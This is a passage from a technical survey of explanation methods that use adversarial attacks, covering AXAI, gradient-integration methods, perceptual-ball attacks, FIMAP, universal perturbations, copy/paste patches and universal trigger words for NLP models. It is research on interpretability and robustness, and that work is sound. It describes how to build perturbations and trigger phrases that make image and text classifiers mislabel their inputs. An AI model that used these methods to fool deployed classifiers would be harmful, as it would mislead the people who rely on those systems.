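Many real networks are only piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the output is a linear function within each one. Elliott, Law and Russell (2021), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, point out that if an image and its closest adversarial example under the Euclidean norm lie in the same region, the difference between them is a rescaled gradient. They describe such an attack as a slightly more robust way of estimating the gradient, because it partly accounts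 for bends in the function between the image and the decision boundary.

An attack can do better than removing features one at a time. In the earlier network with two redundant inputs, any change that lowers the output must alter both. But the gradient is zero when both inputs equal 1, so a gradient-based search starting there would never move.

### AXAI: counting strongly changed pixels

Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, turn an attack into an explanation by locating where its largest changes fall. Their method, AXAI (Adversarial Explanations for Artificial Intelligence), works as follows for an image:

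1. Run an untargeted projected-gradient attack with a Euclidean bound, and subtract the original image from the attacked one.
2. Keep only the strongest changes, those below the 15th or above the 85th percentile of all the changes in the image. Mark each pixel as strongly changed or not.
3. Divide the original image into segments of similar colour and position, using a standard algorithm called QuickShift.
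4. For each segment, compute the density, which is the number of strongly changed pixels divided by the number of pixels in the segment.
5. Return the $K$ segments with the highest density.

The segments are necessary because a Euclidean attack changes almost every pixel a little, and scattered pixels are hard to interpret. Dividing the number of strongly changed pixels by the segment's size keeps large segments from scoring higher just because they contain more pixels. A car door with 120 strongly changed pixels out of 200 has a density of 0.6, while a sky with 900 out of 5,000 has a density of 0.18.

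AXAI needs the Euclidean norm because an attack under the maximum norm can change every pixel by the same amount, as in the linear example, and a threshold could not then separate the pixels. AXAI treats increases and decreases alike, so its scores have no sign, and it ignores how far each change exceeds the threshold. The threshold is a percentile, so about 30% of the changes pass it in every image. Some segment is therefore always the densest, even when the attack failed or the changes are spread almost evenly.

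Rahnama and Tseng chose the 15% threshold by re-attacking only the most strongly changed features until the prediction flipped. To justify using one threshold for all inputs, they compared the distribution of changes across whole test sets and found it roughly symmetric, with no significant differences between the means. This supports reusing the threshold, but it doesn't show that the attack picks out important features, because the changes from an attack that raises some pixels and lowers others will average near zero wherever those pixels are in the image.

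Rahnama and Tseng's most informative example is a photograph that a network labelled "convertible". The attack changed the label to "sports car", and the densest segments included the car's door but not its wheels. They explain that the two classes have similar wheels and different doors, so the door distinguishes them. When they blurred the door, the label again became "sports car". They take this as proof, but they don't report blurring another segment of the same size, so blurring any large part of this car might have had the same effect.

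An untargeted attack ends at whichever class is easiest to reach, so the explanation reflects the difference between the predicted class and that neighbouring class. In a speech model, an attack on the spoken word "three" produced "tree", and AXAI highlighted the opening "thr". A different set of classes would give the same recording a different neighbour and possibly a different explanation, even if the model handled the sound in much the same way. Readers of an AXAI explanation therefore need to know which label the attack produced.

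The user still has to set the attack's size and number of steps, the percentile, the segmentation and $K$. Rahnama and Tseng found that the attack mattered little in one ImageNet example, where a single-step attack and longer ones gave the same segments. Small differences appeared when they used about fifty times as many segments. The segmentation mattered more. In a photograph of a castle, QuickShift merged a wall with a sky of similar colour, so any importance assigned to the wall would also have gone to the sky. Low-resolution images need smaller segments for the same reason.

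### Adversarial path integration

AXAI uses only the end point of an attack. A second family of methods adds up gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, but uses the attack to determine the path. The motive is the difficulty of choosing a baseline. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that a black image is a statistical outlier for most trained image models, and suggests that a baseline suited to every input may not exist. Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, ask why a black image should be preferred to white noise if neither carries any signal.

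Their answer, adversarial gradient integration (AGI), treats classifying an image as a koala as telling it apart from every other class. The probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. With $t$ for the predicted class and $i$ for the others,

$$\nabla_x f^t(x) = -\sum_{i \neq t} \nabla_x f^i(x) .$$

Whatever raises the koala probability must lower the others by the same total. For one false class $i$, AGI starts at the original input with all scores at zero and repeats two updates for every feature $j$:

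$$A_j \leftarrow A_j - \frac{\partial f^t(x)}{\partial x_j}\, d_j, \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j + d_j, \qquad d_j = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial f^i(x)}{\partial x_j}\right).$$

Each step raises the model's output for the false class $i$, and the score $A_j$ measures how much of the fall in the predicted class's output came through feature $j$. The loop stops when the model predicts class $i$ or after a set number of steps. AGI then repeats the search for other false classes and sums the results. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes, so Pan and colleagues sampled 20 false classes at random. They used a step size of 0.05 and at most 20 steps per class.

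In the linear example, let the score for refusal be $-f$. Each step lowers income and savings by 0.05. After 20 steps the applicant is at $(0, 3)$, where $f = 1$ and the model still approves. AGI stops there and returns scores of 3 for income and 1 for savings, even though the attack has failed, because the printed algorithm doesn't check for success. Five more steps would reach the boundary and give scores of 3.75 and 1.25, which add up to the full drop of 5, as completeness requires. Completeness holds along any route if the steps are small enough, but the ranking can differ. AGI ranks income first here, whereas integrated gradients from a zero baseline ranks savings first.

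The sign of an AGI score also means something different from the sign of a contribution measured from a zero baseline. With only two classes, the gradient of the false class is the opposite of that of the predicted class, so every update adds $\varepsilon$ times the absolute value of the gradient and no score can be negative. A debt that counts against an applicant would have a negative contribution from a zero baseline, but AGI would give it a positive score because the search can lower the model's score for the applicant by raising the debt. With many classes, scores can be negative, but a positive one still can't be read as evidence for the prediction.

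AGI's search in effect finds a reference, although Pan and colleagues describe the method as doing without one. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes a close relative, boundary-based integrated gradients, which explicitly uses an adversarial example as the baseline and then accumulates gradients much as ordinary integrated gradients does. The warning from Sundararajan and colleagues about artefacts from adversarially built baselines applies to both methods. A defender of AGI can reply that these artefacts are real weaknesses of the model, so an account of what separates two classes for this model ought to include them. That is a good reply for someone debugging the model, but not for someone who wants to know which visible part of the photograph mattered.

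The argument for AGI's curved route is weaker. Following the gradient back to the input does not always give the shortest path in the network's last hidden layer, where the final step to the output is linear, though Pan and colleagues argue that it does. Suppose a network with two input features has the hidden layer $(2x_1, x_2)$ and outputs the sum of its two values. The shortest path in the hidden layer is straight and changes both values equally. But the gradient at the input is $(2, 1)$, and a step in that direction changes the hidden values by $(4, 1)$. Taking the sign of the gradient changes the direction again. AGI's route may still work well in practice.

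The choice of false class can visibly change the explanation. For one photograph of a koala, the map for the false class "toilet tissue" highlighted only the koala, while the map for "polecat" also highlighted the tree trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the model uses the trunk because koalas live in trees and polecats don't. That is plausible, but the heatmap shows only that the trunk affected the comparison. The summed map hides such differences, so the map for a single false class is more useful for studying a particular confusion between two classes.

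Besides the classes, the user chooses the step size, the maximum number of steps and how to draw the map. Pan and colleagues set every value below the 80th percentile to one common minimum before display, which makes four-fifths of each heatmap look blank and partly explains its clean background. They treated the competing methods the same way, which keeps the comparison even.

### Exchanging the attack

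Later work kept the integral and changed the attack. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, extend an earlier method called AttEXplore, whose score for feature $i$ is

$$A_i = \int \Delta x_i^t \; g_i(x^t)\, dt ,$$

where $\Delta x^t$ is the movement at step $t$ and $g$ is the gradient of the loss. The scores therefore add up to the rise in the loss, whereas AGI's add up to the fall in one class's probability. The extended framework allows the user to take $g$ from any of ten attacks designed to transfer from one model to another. Some of these attacks average gradients over shifted or rescaled copies of the image. Others carry momentum, so that each step keeps part of the previous direction.

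The choice of attack makes a large difference. Zhu and colleagues compared explanations by their insertion score, which is higher when restoring the top-ranked pixels quickly brings back the model's prediction. On the ResNet-50 network, the score was 0.27 with the basic iterative attack and 0.44 with the best transferable attack. No attack was best on all five networks, and their final version, AttEXplore++, uses one attack for some networks and another for the rest. A user with a new network would have to repeat the comparison or guess which attack to use.

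Momentum also has a drawback that the insertion score does not measure. The scores add up to the change in the loss only if $g$ is the true gradient at each point. The momentum formulas divide each new gradient by its size and add a fraction of the old one, so the total no longer corresponds to any change in the model's output. The ranking of pixels may still be useful, but a pixel's score can no longer be read as its share of the change.

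Zhu and colleagues prefer transferable attacks, which are tuned to fool many networks, because the decision boundary of a single trained network is rough and the smallest change that crosses it may exploit an accident of training. But a bank that wants to explain its own model may care about those accidents. A transferable attack could favour features that many networks share over quirks that decide cases in the bank's model.

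The user chooses several of the framework's settings, including the perturbation limit, the amount of noise and the probability of transforming the image at each step. Raising that probability improved the insertion score on three networks but made the original AttEXplore worse on the other two. The average scores barely changed with the random seed, which suggests that comparisons between methods don't depend much on it. This is weaker evidence that any particular heatmap would stay the same, because different heatmaps can have the same score.

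*ABE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends this line of work with a toolkit that combines 17 attribution methods and lets users supply their own rule for moving the input. Its general formulation is meant to preserve completeness whatever the rule. Zhu and colleagues criticise AGI for using only targeted attacks on a single model. Their toolkit can also choose an explanation automatically, using insertion scores and the corresponding scores for deleting pixels. The user then doesn't have to pick an attack, but the explanation depends on the metric instead. Zhu and colleagues credit attack-based methods with not needing reference inputs, but later say that adversarial examples can serve as reference inputs, which fits the mathematics better.

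### The perceptual ball

Elliott and colleagues point out that ordinary attacks scatter changes over the whole image, even though the smallest edit that stops a classifier from recognizing a bird ought to alter the bird. They say this happens because an image has so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them add up, and because a deep network can amplify a well-chosen small change from layer to layer.

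Their remedy is to penalise the amplification. Let $M(x')$ be the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, so that the label changes once $M$ falls below zero. The search minimises

$$\bigl(M(x') - T\bigr)^2 + \lambda' \sum_{l \in L} \bigl\lVert C^{(l)}(x') - C^{(l)}(x) \bigr\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the margin towards a negative target $T$. The last keeps the new image $x'$ close to the original. The middle term, which is new, penalizes changes in the activity $C^{(l)}(x)$ of each layer $l$ in a chosen set $L$. The "perceptual ball" is the set of images for which this change stays within some limit. Elliott and colleagues draw the explanation by averaging the squared change in each pixel over its colour channels and blurring the result.

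The altered images still looked unchanged to a person, but the changes concentrated on objects. The changes became more compact as the penalty covered more layers. In images with several things, such as a dragonfly on a fern, the changes mostly stayed on one.

The middle term amounts to a new norm that depends on how the network is built. Two networks can compute the same loan score in different ways. In the first, a hidden layer passes income and savings on unchanged, and the output adds them with weights 3 and 1. In the second, the hidden layer triples income and the output adds the two values. If the search penalises only changes in the hidden layer, the smallest change that brings the score to 0 is $(-1.5, -0.5)$ for the first network and $(-0.83, -2.5)$ for the second. Income therefore ranks higher in the first explanation and savings in the second, although the networks give every applicant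 the same score. The method breaks implementation invariance, the requirement that models with identical outputs receive identical attributions. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user wants to explain the network's decisions or its internal workings.

An explanation that concentrates on the object isn't automatically more faithful either. Elliott and colleagues list a localisation error in which the legs of a person behind a lawnmower came out as important. But if the network had learned that lawnmowers usually have someone behind them, highlighting the legs would be correct.

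Users have to choose the layers, $T$, both $\lambda$ weights and the width of the blur. Elliott and colleagues set $T = -2$, $\lambda' = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda = 1$ for most of their experiments, and picked the layers by trying many combinations on the benchmark tasks. Layers 4 to 9 worked best for drawing boxes around objects, while a single layer with a much wider blur worked best for pointing at an object. Someone without labelled objects to tune on would have no comparable way to choose these settings.

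### FIMAP: training a network to produce the changes

All the methods so far run a new search for each input and need the model's gradients. Feature Importance by Minimal Adversarial Perturbation (*FIMAP*; Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) avoids both requirements by training a second network to output the change directly. The procedure has two stages.

First, they train a surrogate $s$, a neural network that imitates the original model's answers. The original can be anything that returns labels, such as a random forest, which has no useful gradients. Then they freeze the surrogate and train a perturbation network $g$, which takes an input $x_n$ and returns a change to it, by minimising

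$$\sum_n \Bigl[\, \mathrm{loss}\bigl(s(x_n + g(x_n)),\ \text{opposite label}\bigr) + \lambda\, R\bigl(g(x_n)\bigr) \Bigr],$$

where $R$ penalises the Euclidean size of the change. After training, one pass through $g$ explains any new input. On a synthetic dataset with two features, training took 53.5 seconds and the next 2,000 explanations about a hundredth of a second, compared with 214 seconds for LIME. An unusually small change also signals that the input lies close to the decision boundary and may deserve a second look.

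In a linear model, the change points directly against the weights, as the Euclidean attack does in the loan example. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues reverse the sign of this change and compare it with LIME's coefficients. On the synthetic data, the two sets of vectors were nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. FIMAP recovers the model's slopes, although the paper describes the reversed change as the vector of feature contributions. In the loan example, the reversed change is $(1.5, 0.5)$, which is proportional to the weights $(3, 1)$, while the contributions from a zero baseline are $(3, 4)$.

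The method also recovers only approximate slopes, and they are the surrogate's rather than the original model's. On a census dataset used to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, the surrogate matched the random forest in 88% of cases, and the perturbation network achieved the opposite label in 85%. The attack failed on the remaining inputs, so a user should run every altered input through the original model before relying on it.

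The census data also contained categories, such as occupation, that cannot be changed by adding a small number. FIMAP handles these by having $g$ output a probability for each category and drawing one, and it adds a penalty, $\eta$, whenever the category changes. The user has to decide how large a change of occupation is compared with a change in age, which Chapman-Rounds and colleagues call an open question. They set $\eta$ to 2 and $\lambda$ to 0.1, because lower values of $\eta$ produced so many changes of category that the explanations became uninformative.

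In one of their examples, the forest placed a 36-year-old Black man in the lower income group. FIMAP changed his race to white, raised his age to 40.5 and increased his weekly hours from 40 to 42.7, and the prediction rose to the higher group. Chapman-Rounds and colleagues conclude that changing his race was sufficient, but the example doesn't establish that because his age and hours changed too. An auditor can test whether race alone decides a case by changing only that field and running the forest again. In another example, FIMAP changed a woman's sex to male, added almost eight years to her age and removed four years of education, and her predicted income went up. The lost education is hard to interpret as a reason for a higher income, and Chapman-Rounds and colleagues suspect that it reflects correlations in the forest's decision boundary.

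## Attacks that work across many inputs and show what a model has learned

A change that turns one approved application into a refusal may exploit something peculiar to that application. Suppose the bank's model scores applicants under 25 slightly lower, and one applicant has just turned 25 and has a score barely above the threshold. An attack on her application could succeed by making her a month younger. The same change to all of last year's ten thousand applications would alter almost no decisions. A single change that turned most approvals into refusals would have to act on something the model uses across applications.

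A search for a universal perturbation looks for such a change by averaging gradients over many inputs. Write the gradient for input $i$ as $c + e_i$, where $c$ is the part common to all inputs and $e_i$ is the part peculiar to this one. The average over $n$ inputs is

$$c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

If the parts peculiar to each input are unrelated and similar in size, their average over $n$ inputs is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as large as a single one. With 32 inputs that is less than a fifth, so the common part stands out. As with average attributions, a reason that applies to only 1% of applicants has little effect on the average, so a universal change is unlikely to reveal it.

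Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, observe that ordinary universal perturbations, which are single changes that work on many images, have more regular shapes than changes made for one image but still don't resemble objects. They attribute this lack of resemblance to the untargeted objective. They reason that if the change had to move every image into the same class, it would have to contain what the classifier treats as typical of that class.

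### Building up a pattern for one class

Their method looks for one perturbation $p$ that gives a set of images the highest average probability of a chosen target label:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{I}\bigl[P(\text{target} \mid I + p)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p \rVert_2 \le \eta .$$

One image $d$, called the seed, takes part in every step, while the others change. The search runs as follows:

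1. Draw a random batch of other images, apply the current perturbation to them and to the seed, and clip the results to valid pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the target label, both for the seed and for each image in the batch, and combine them into one direction.
3. Smooth this direction with running averages of earlier gradients and their squares, as the Adam training algorithm does.
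4. Try a step forwards and a step backwards, and keep whichever gives the target label the higher average probability.
5. If the perturbation is now longer than $\eta$, shrink it back to that length.
6. Stop when the average probability of the target label reaches a threshold $\gamma$.

The second step uses the formula

$$g = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla J(d) + \tfrac{\xi}{2}\,\operatorname{mean}_i \nabla J(d_i), \qquad \xi = \frac{\lVert \nabla J(d) \rVert}{\operatorname{mean}_i \lVert \nabla J(d_i) \rVert},$$

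where $J$ is the loss for the target label and the $d_i$ are the other images in the batch. The factor $\xi$ corrects for gradients of different sizes. It also gives the seed a great deal of influence. An average of vectors is never longer than their average length, so the second term can never be longer than the first. If the gradients of 31 other images point in unrelated directions, the second term is only about 0.18 times as long. Each new gradient therefore owes at least as much to the seed as to all the other images together, although the stopping rule still requires the result to work on the whole batch.

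A second procedure then refines the pattern. It feeds the perturbation itself into the network's convolutional layers, which detect local visual patterns, and averages their final activations into one coarse map. An automatic threshold divides the map into strong and weak regions. The procedure multiplies the perturbation by 5 where the map is strong, sets it to zero elsewhere, and returns it to the first search. After the first refinement, the procedure repeats every 50 iterations, up to 300.

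Jalwana and colleagues used 256 random photographs from ImageNet in batches of 32, with $\gamma$ set to 0.8 and $\eta$ to 10. On the VGG-16 network, the search produced shapes that a person can connect with the target label. The same happened for two randomly chosen labels on three other networks. None of these networks had been trained to resist attacks. The search could not have copied the shapes from the photographs, because none of them came from the target class.

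The user can also influence where a shape appears. When Jalwana and colleagues covered the same square of every photograph with a uniform patch, patterns for "centipede" formed on or near the square. The images were identical there, so their gradients were more similar and averaging did not cancel them out. The position of a shape is therefore weak evidence about where the network usually detects an object.

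### Do the patterns show human-like perception?

Other researchers had argued that ordinary networks process images differently from people, partly because the changes that fool the networks look like noise. Jalwana and colleagues say that their patterns "drastically weaken" this argument.

The evidence for the patterns is mainly visual. In the figures, the target label appears next to each pattern, and finding a nail in a picture labelled "nail" is much easier than naming the object without help. No one asked viewers to identify unlabelled patterns, or counted how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes give a recognisable one. Jalwana and colleagues did test patterns from one network on other networks, which assigned the intended label with high confidence, but they give no figures. Agreement between networks also doesn't show that people would recognise the patterns, since networks trained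 on the same photographs can respond to the same features in ways that people don't.

The settings also favour clear pictures. Jalwana and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 because it gave visually clear results. The refinement step keeps the regions that most strongly activate the convolutional layers and deletes the rest, including any diffuse, noise-like part that may have helped to change the label. The researchers describe this step as faithful to the model because it uses no outside information about what objects look like. That is true, but the step still selects what to keep, and the finished picture doesn't show how much the discarded part contributed. However, a sequence of images for "nail" shows the shape emerging before any refinement.

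Different seeds gave different patterns for the same label. Jalwana and colleagues take this as a sign that the network has learned the general idea of the object. The heavy weight on the seed is a simpler explanation for the variety, but it doesn't explain why the shapes remain recognisable.

Even if every pattern were recognisable, that would show only that the network responds to some shapes that people also associate with the class. The network may also respond to patterns that people can't see, and the noise-like attacks on single images still work. Whether that noise carries real features of the classes is a separate dispute, which experiments with controlled training data address more directly.

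Jalwana and colleagues also used their attack to generate images, fill in missing regions and turn sketches into photographs. These results are weak evidence about ordinary networks, because they come from a robust classifier, which is trained on attacked images so that small changes affect it less. Researchers already knew that perturbations for robust classifiers look like objects. The starting images for these tasks also came from the average and variation of real photographs of the target class, so some of the likeness to real objects could come from those photographs.

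### Moving a whole class to another label

*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues, 2021) extends this work by searching for a change that affects one class and leaves the others alone. Half of each batch comes from a source class, such as ostriches, and the search pushes these images towards the target label, such as "zebra". The other half comes from other classes, and the search pushes these images towards their correct labels. A successful change would show what separates ostriches from zebras for this network, not just what makes any image look like a zebra.

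They tested ten pairs of classes on images not used in the search. The table gives the average share of images that received the target label under a limit on either the maximum norm or the Euclidean norm of the change.

| Network | Source class, maximum norm | Other classes, maximum norm | Source class, Euclidean norm | Other classes, Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 80.6% | 29.9% | 87.4% | 30.4% |
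| ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 31.1% | 89.8% | 38.0% |
| Inception-V3 | 71.0% | 24.1% | 70.8% | 45.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 86.4% | 37.1% | 90.2% | 56.0% |

The changes altered the network's label for most of the source images, but also for between a quarter and more than half of the others. This spillover is high for a method of explanation, because much of each change must be a general push towards the target label, although Akhtar and colleagues call it relatively low. The attack was far more specific on a face-recognition network, where it switched one person's identity to another's in about 80% of images and affected fewer than 2% of images of other people.

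When Akhtar and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation's size and continued the search until every test image of the source class moved to the target class, features of the target class appeared in the perturbation. This variant has no refinement step, so it is better evidence that the shapes do not depend on filtering. But the perturbation is no longer small, and a large enough one can draw the target object over the photograph, which makes it less surprising that a network labels the image as the target.

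Akhtar and colleagues also used the length of the unlimited change to measure how far apart two classes are for MobileNet-V2. Moving 95% of airship images to "school bus" took a change of length 3,930 on average, while moving school buses to "airship" took 6,587. They suggest that airships occupy a compact region of the input space and school buses a flat, spread-out one. These lengths aren't enough to establish this, because the search may not have found the shortest change, and a varied set of photographs may need a longer shared change whatever the shape of the region.

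Most of the labels that images received on the way to the target were other means of transport, which suggests that the network places similar vehicles near each other. The exceptions occurred when the target was "school bus".

### Feature-level attacks

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues wanted attacks that a person could describe in words and then check. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), they attacked a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet by changing the internal values of an image generator, BigGAN (2018), instead of changing pixels directly. A generator is a network that turns numbers into realistic pictures, so changing its internal values tends to produce objects and textures rather than the noise a pixel attack would produce.

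The most successful version generates a square patch that covers one sixteenth of a photograph. The search adjusts a change $\delta$ to the generator's internal values to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Bigl[L\bigl(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\bigr) + R\bigl(A(x,\delta,t,l)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $A$ transforms the patch by $t$, for instance by blurring or rotating it, and pastes it into photograph $x$ at position $l$. $C$ is the classifier and $L$ is its loss for the target class. The average runs over random photographs, transformations and positions, so the patch's effect can't depend on the details of one scene. The penalty $R$ discourages fine-grained noise.

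A patch that shows a fly would reveal little by making the classifier output "fly". Casper and colleagues therefore offer three optional "disguise" terms in $R$. The terms reward a patch for looking realistic, for looking like some definite class, and for not looking like the target class. Separate networks score all three, and their scores can differ from a person's judgement. One patch with the target "pufferfish" looked like a crane at full size but had some of a pufferfish's colouring, which may have become more prominent when the patch was shrunk.

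The patches kept some of their effect when printed. Casper and colleagues printed the ten best of 100 disguised patches and photographed each next to nine objects. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 0.31, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the effect varied widely. By comparison, shrunken photographs of the target class, used as patches in digital images, gave an average confidence of only 0.0024.

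A person may misinterpret a patch by focusing on its coloured circles when the classifier is responding to a faint texture in the same pixels. The patch's robustness to blurring and rotation doesn't rule this out.

### Copy/paste tests

Casper and colleagues addressed the problem with a copy/paste test. A person looks at several generated patches, names a feature they share, and pastes a natural picture of something with that feature into new photographs. If the classifier makes the predicted mistake, the named feature probably matters, since the natural picture is unlikely to contain the same hidden texture as the patches.

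In the best-known example, the search was for patches that make a classifier label bees as flies. The patches contained coloured circles that suggested a traffic light. Pasting a picture of a traffic light into one photograph changed the classifier's label from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence. The features also depended on the source class, since patches designed to make the classifier label traffic lights as flies looked different. Pictures generated to represent "fly" by itself gave little hint of traffic lights, so the attack found something specific to bees and flies together.

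The 97% figure comes from one photograph. For each such attack, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural pictures and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, in which confidence in the target rose most. They also made the patches for these tests without the disguise terms. The example shows that the mistake can happen, but not how often. It also doesn't show that the coloured circles caused the mistake, because the traffic light has a dark casing too and may cover part of the bee. Pasting in equally large objects without circles would have been a useful control.

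*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) measured how often such mistakes occur. Its tool, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), automates the search for a matching picture, which a person would otherwise do. It generates 30 patches for a pair of classes and keeps the ten strongest. It then compares the network's internal response to these patches with its response to 265,457 candidate pictures, nearly all of them natural, and takes the 300 pictures with the most similar responses. It excludes any picture for which the target is among the network's ten most likely labels. Finally, it pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that most raise the network's confidence in the target.

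Casper and colleagues used SNAFUE to find working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of. In most cases, the patches had features similar to those that people had found. They then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that a ResNet-18 network most often confused it with, which gave 50,000 selected patches. They counted a patch as successful if it raised the share of photographs labelled as the target by at least 50 percentage points.

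- Among the 50,000 selected patches, 3,451 succeeded, or 6.9%.
- For patches cut from photographs of the target class, the rate was 10.4% with the same degree of screening.
- For 963 of the 5,000 pairs, the best patch succeeded.
- For unrelated classes, with clothing as the source and traffic objects as the target, one patch in 1,000 succeeded.

The second figure shows that even a piece of the target object usually fails to change the label, so 6.9% is a substantial rate for pictures that the network does not itself associate with the target. Measuring how much the generated patches helped the search would require a comparison with random natural pictures that had gone through the same screening. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so the photographs used to choose the patches also appear to be the ones used to score them, which would make the rates somewhat too high.

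The results for unrelated classes suggest that interpreting generated patches by eye can be misleading. Those patches usually succeeded on more than half of the photographs, but their closest natural counterparts almost never did. Either SNAFUE missed the right pictures, or the generated patches worked through details that natural objects lack. In the second case, naming the object visible in a patch would not explain why the patch worked.

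Patches of cats made the network label envelopes as cartons, possibly because the training photographs often show cats with cartons. Patches of young children made it label tandem bicycles as tricycles, possibly because the photographs often show children with tricycles. In other cases the network confused things that look alike, as when patches of black and white birds led to the label "killer whale".

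A person still has to work out what the selected pictures have in common, which can be difficult. For an attack that made the network mistake one breed of brown dog for another, the pictures shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and Casper and colleagues could not tell which mattered. SNAFUE also made the network label hippopotamuses as Indian elephants by pasting in African elephants, which reveals little about the network. An automatic captioning system correctly summarised the sets of cats and children but missed the stripes that other pictures shared.

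These tests measure whether a description predicts new mistakes, but they can't show whether the search has found all the important mistakes. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) approaches that question by planting known faults in a network. The quality of the generator also limits the method, and Casper, Nadeau and colleagues expected better generators to improve it.

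### Trigger words and regularities in a dataset

With text, researchers can compare the result of a universal attack directly with word counts in the training data. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short sequences of words that make a model give a chosen answer when placed before any input. The search starts with a neutral word such as "the", estimates the most helpful replacements from gradients averaged over a batch, and keeps the best.

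Some triggers are uninformative because they change what the text means. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 91% to 9% by putting the words "sucks lifeless lifeless" in front of them. Words drawn at random and then selected for their effect reduced accuracy to 11%, and they were also insults. Wallace and colleagues excluded words with an obvious sentiment for this reason, much as the disguise terms exclude patches that resemble the target.

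Their most informative result concerns SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis made one model label 99.43% of the entailment examples as contradictions. "Nobody" is a negative word and might change the right answer, but "championship", which negates nothing, also reduced accuracy on entailment examples from about 90% to below 1% in all three models tested.

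Wallace and colleagues traced the effect to the data with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)} .$$

The triggers ranked high on this measure for the labels they produced, and "nobody" ranked first for contradiction. Wallace and colleagues then took words that ranked high for contradiction and used them as triggers without any search. The words "no", "tv" and "naked" reduced one model's accuracy on entailment examples to 2.26%, 1.45% and 3.77%. Because the word counts predicted the model's mistakes, this is stronger evidence than a list of triggers with a plausible explanation.

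Later work supports the same account. *MINIMAL* (2021) reports that triggers built from the hypothesis alone work as well as those built from both the premise and the hypothesis. It also cites an earlier finding that a model can reach 67% accuracy on SNLI without the premise. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) reports that a model became more resistant to the triggers after further training on examples in which the trigger words occurred equally often with every label.

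Universal triggers can't expose every regularity that a model uses. They reduced accuracy on contradiction examples by only 8 to 19 percentage points. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this, because it would have to repeat different words for each pair. Similarly, any universal change can reveal that a model relies on particular words or patterns, but not that it relies on how the parts of an input relate to each other.

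Word counts explained much less on SQuAD, a dataset of questions that a model answers by selecting words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a target answer, such as "new york" for questions that begin with "where", and searched for surrounding words that would make the model select it. Some of these words, such as "because" for "why" questions, often appear next to real answers in the data. Others rarely or never do, and triggers made only from frequent neighbours worked barely better than inserting the answer by itself. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the full triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where" and 96% of the time for "why". The model was choosing an answer largely because it was of the right type, such as a place for "where", which counts of neighbouring words could not have shown.

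## What can be proved about attributions and attacks

### What a successful attack proves

Suppose an attack changes an applicant's income and savings but no other field, and the model's decision switches from approval to refusal. The model must then depend on income, savings or both, because a model that ignored both fields would have given the two applications the same score. This proof needs no assumptions about the model, and an auditor can confirm it by running the model twice. However, it applies only to the changed features as a group. FIMAP's joint change to a man's race, age and working hours proved only that the random forest used at least one of the three. The proof also holds when the inputs are off-distribution, so the dependence may never affect a real applicant.

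A failed attack does not by itself prove that no adversarial example exists. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva point out in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019) that most white-box attacks are gradient-based heuristics, which can miss an adversarial example. This happens in the earlier network with two redundant inputs, where a gradient-based search never moves.

An exhaustive verifier can prove that no such change exists in a given region of inputs. It translates the network into constraints and uses a solver to search the region for an input that satisfies them and receives a different prediction. A ReLU network is linear once the solver has fixed which units output 0. If the solver rules out every combination of zero and nonzero units, no successful change exists in that region. Fifty units have up to $2^{50}$ combinations, about a million billion, so a practical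 solver has to rule out many at once. The amount of computation depends heavily on how many units can switch within the region, so a small region around one input is much easier to verify than the whole input space.

### Sufficient sets and minimal changes

Attacks look for changes that alter a prediction. One can also ask which features are enough to guarantee it. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady income and also has either savings or a guarantor. With 1 for "has" and 0 for "lacks", the rule is

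$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3) ,$$

where $x_1$ is income, $x_2$ savings and $x_3$ a guarantor. Consider an applicant with all three, $(1,1,1)$.

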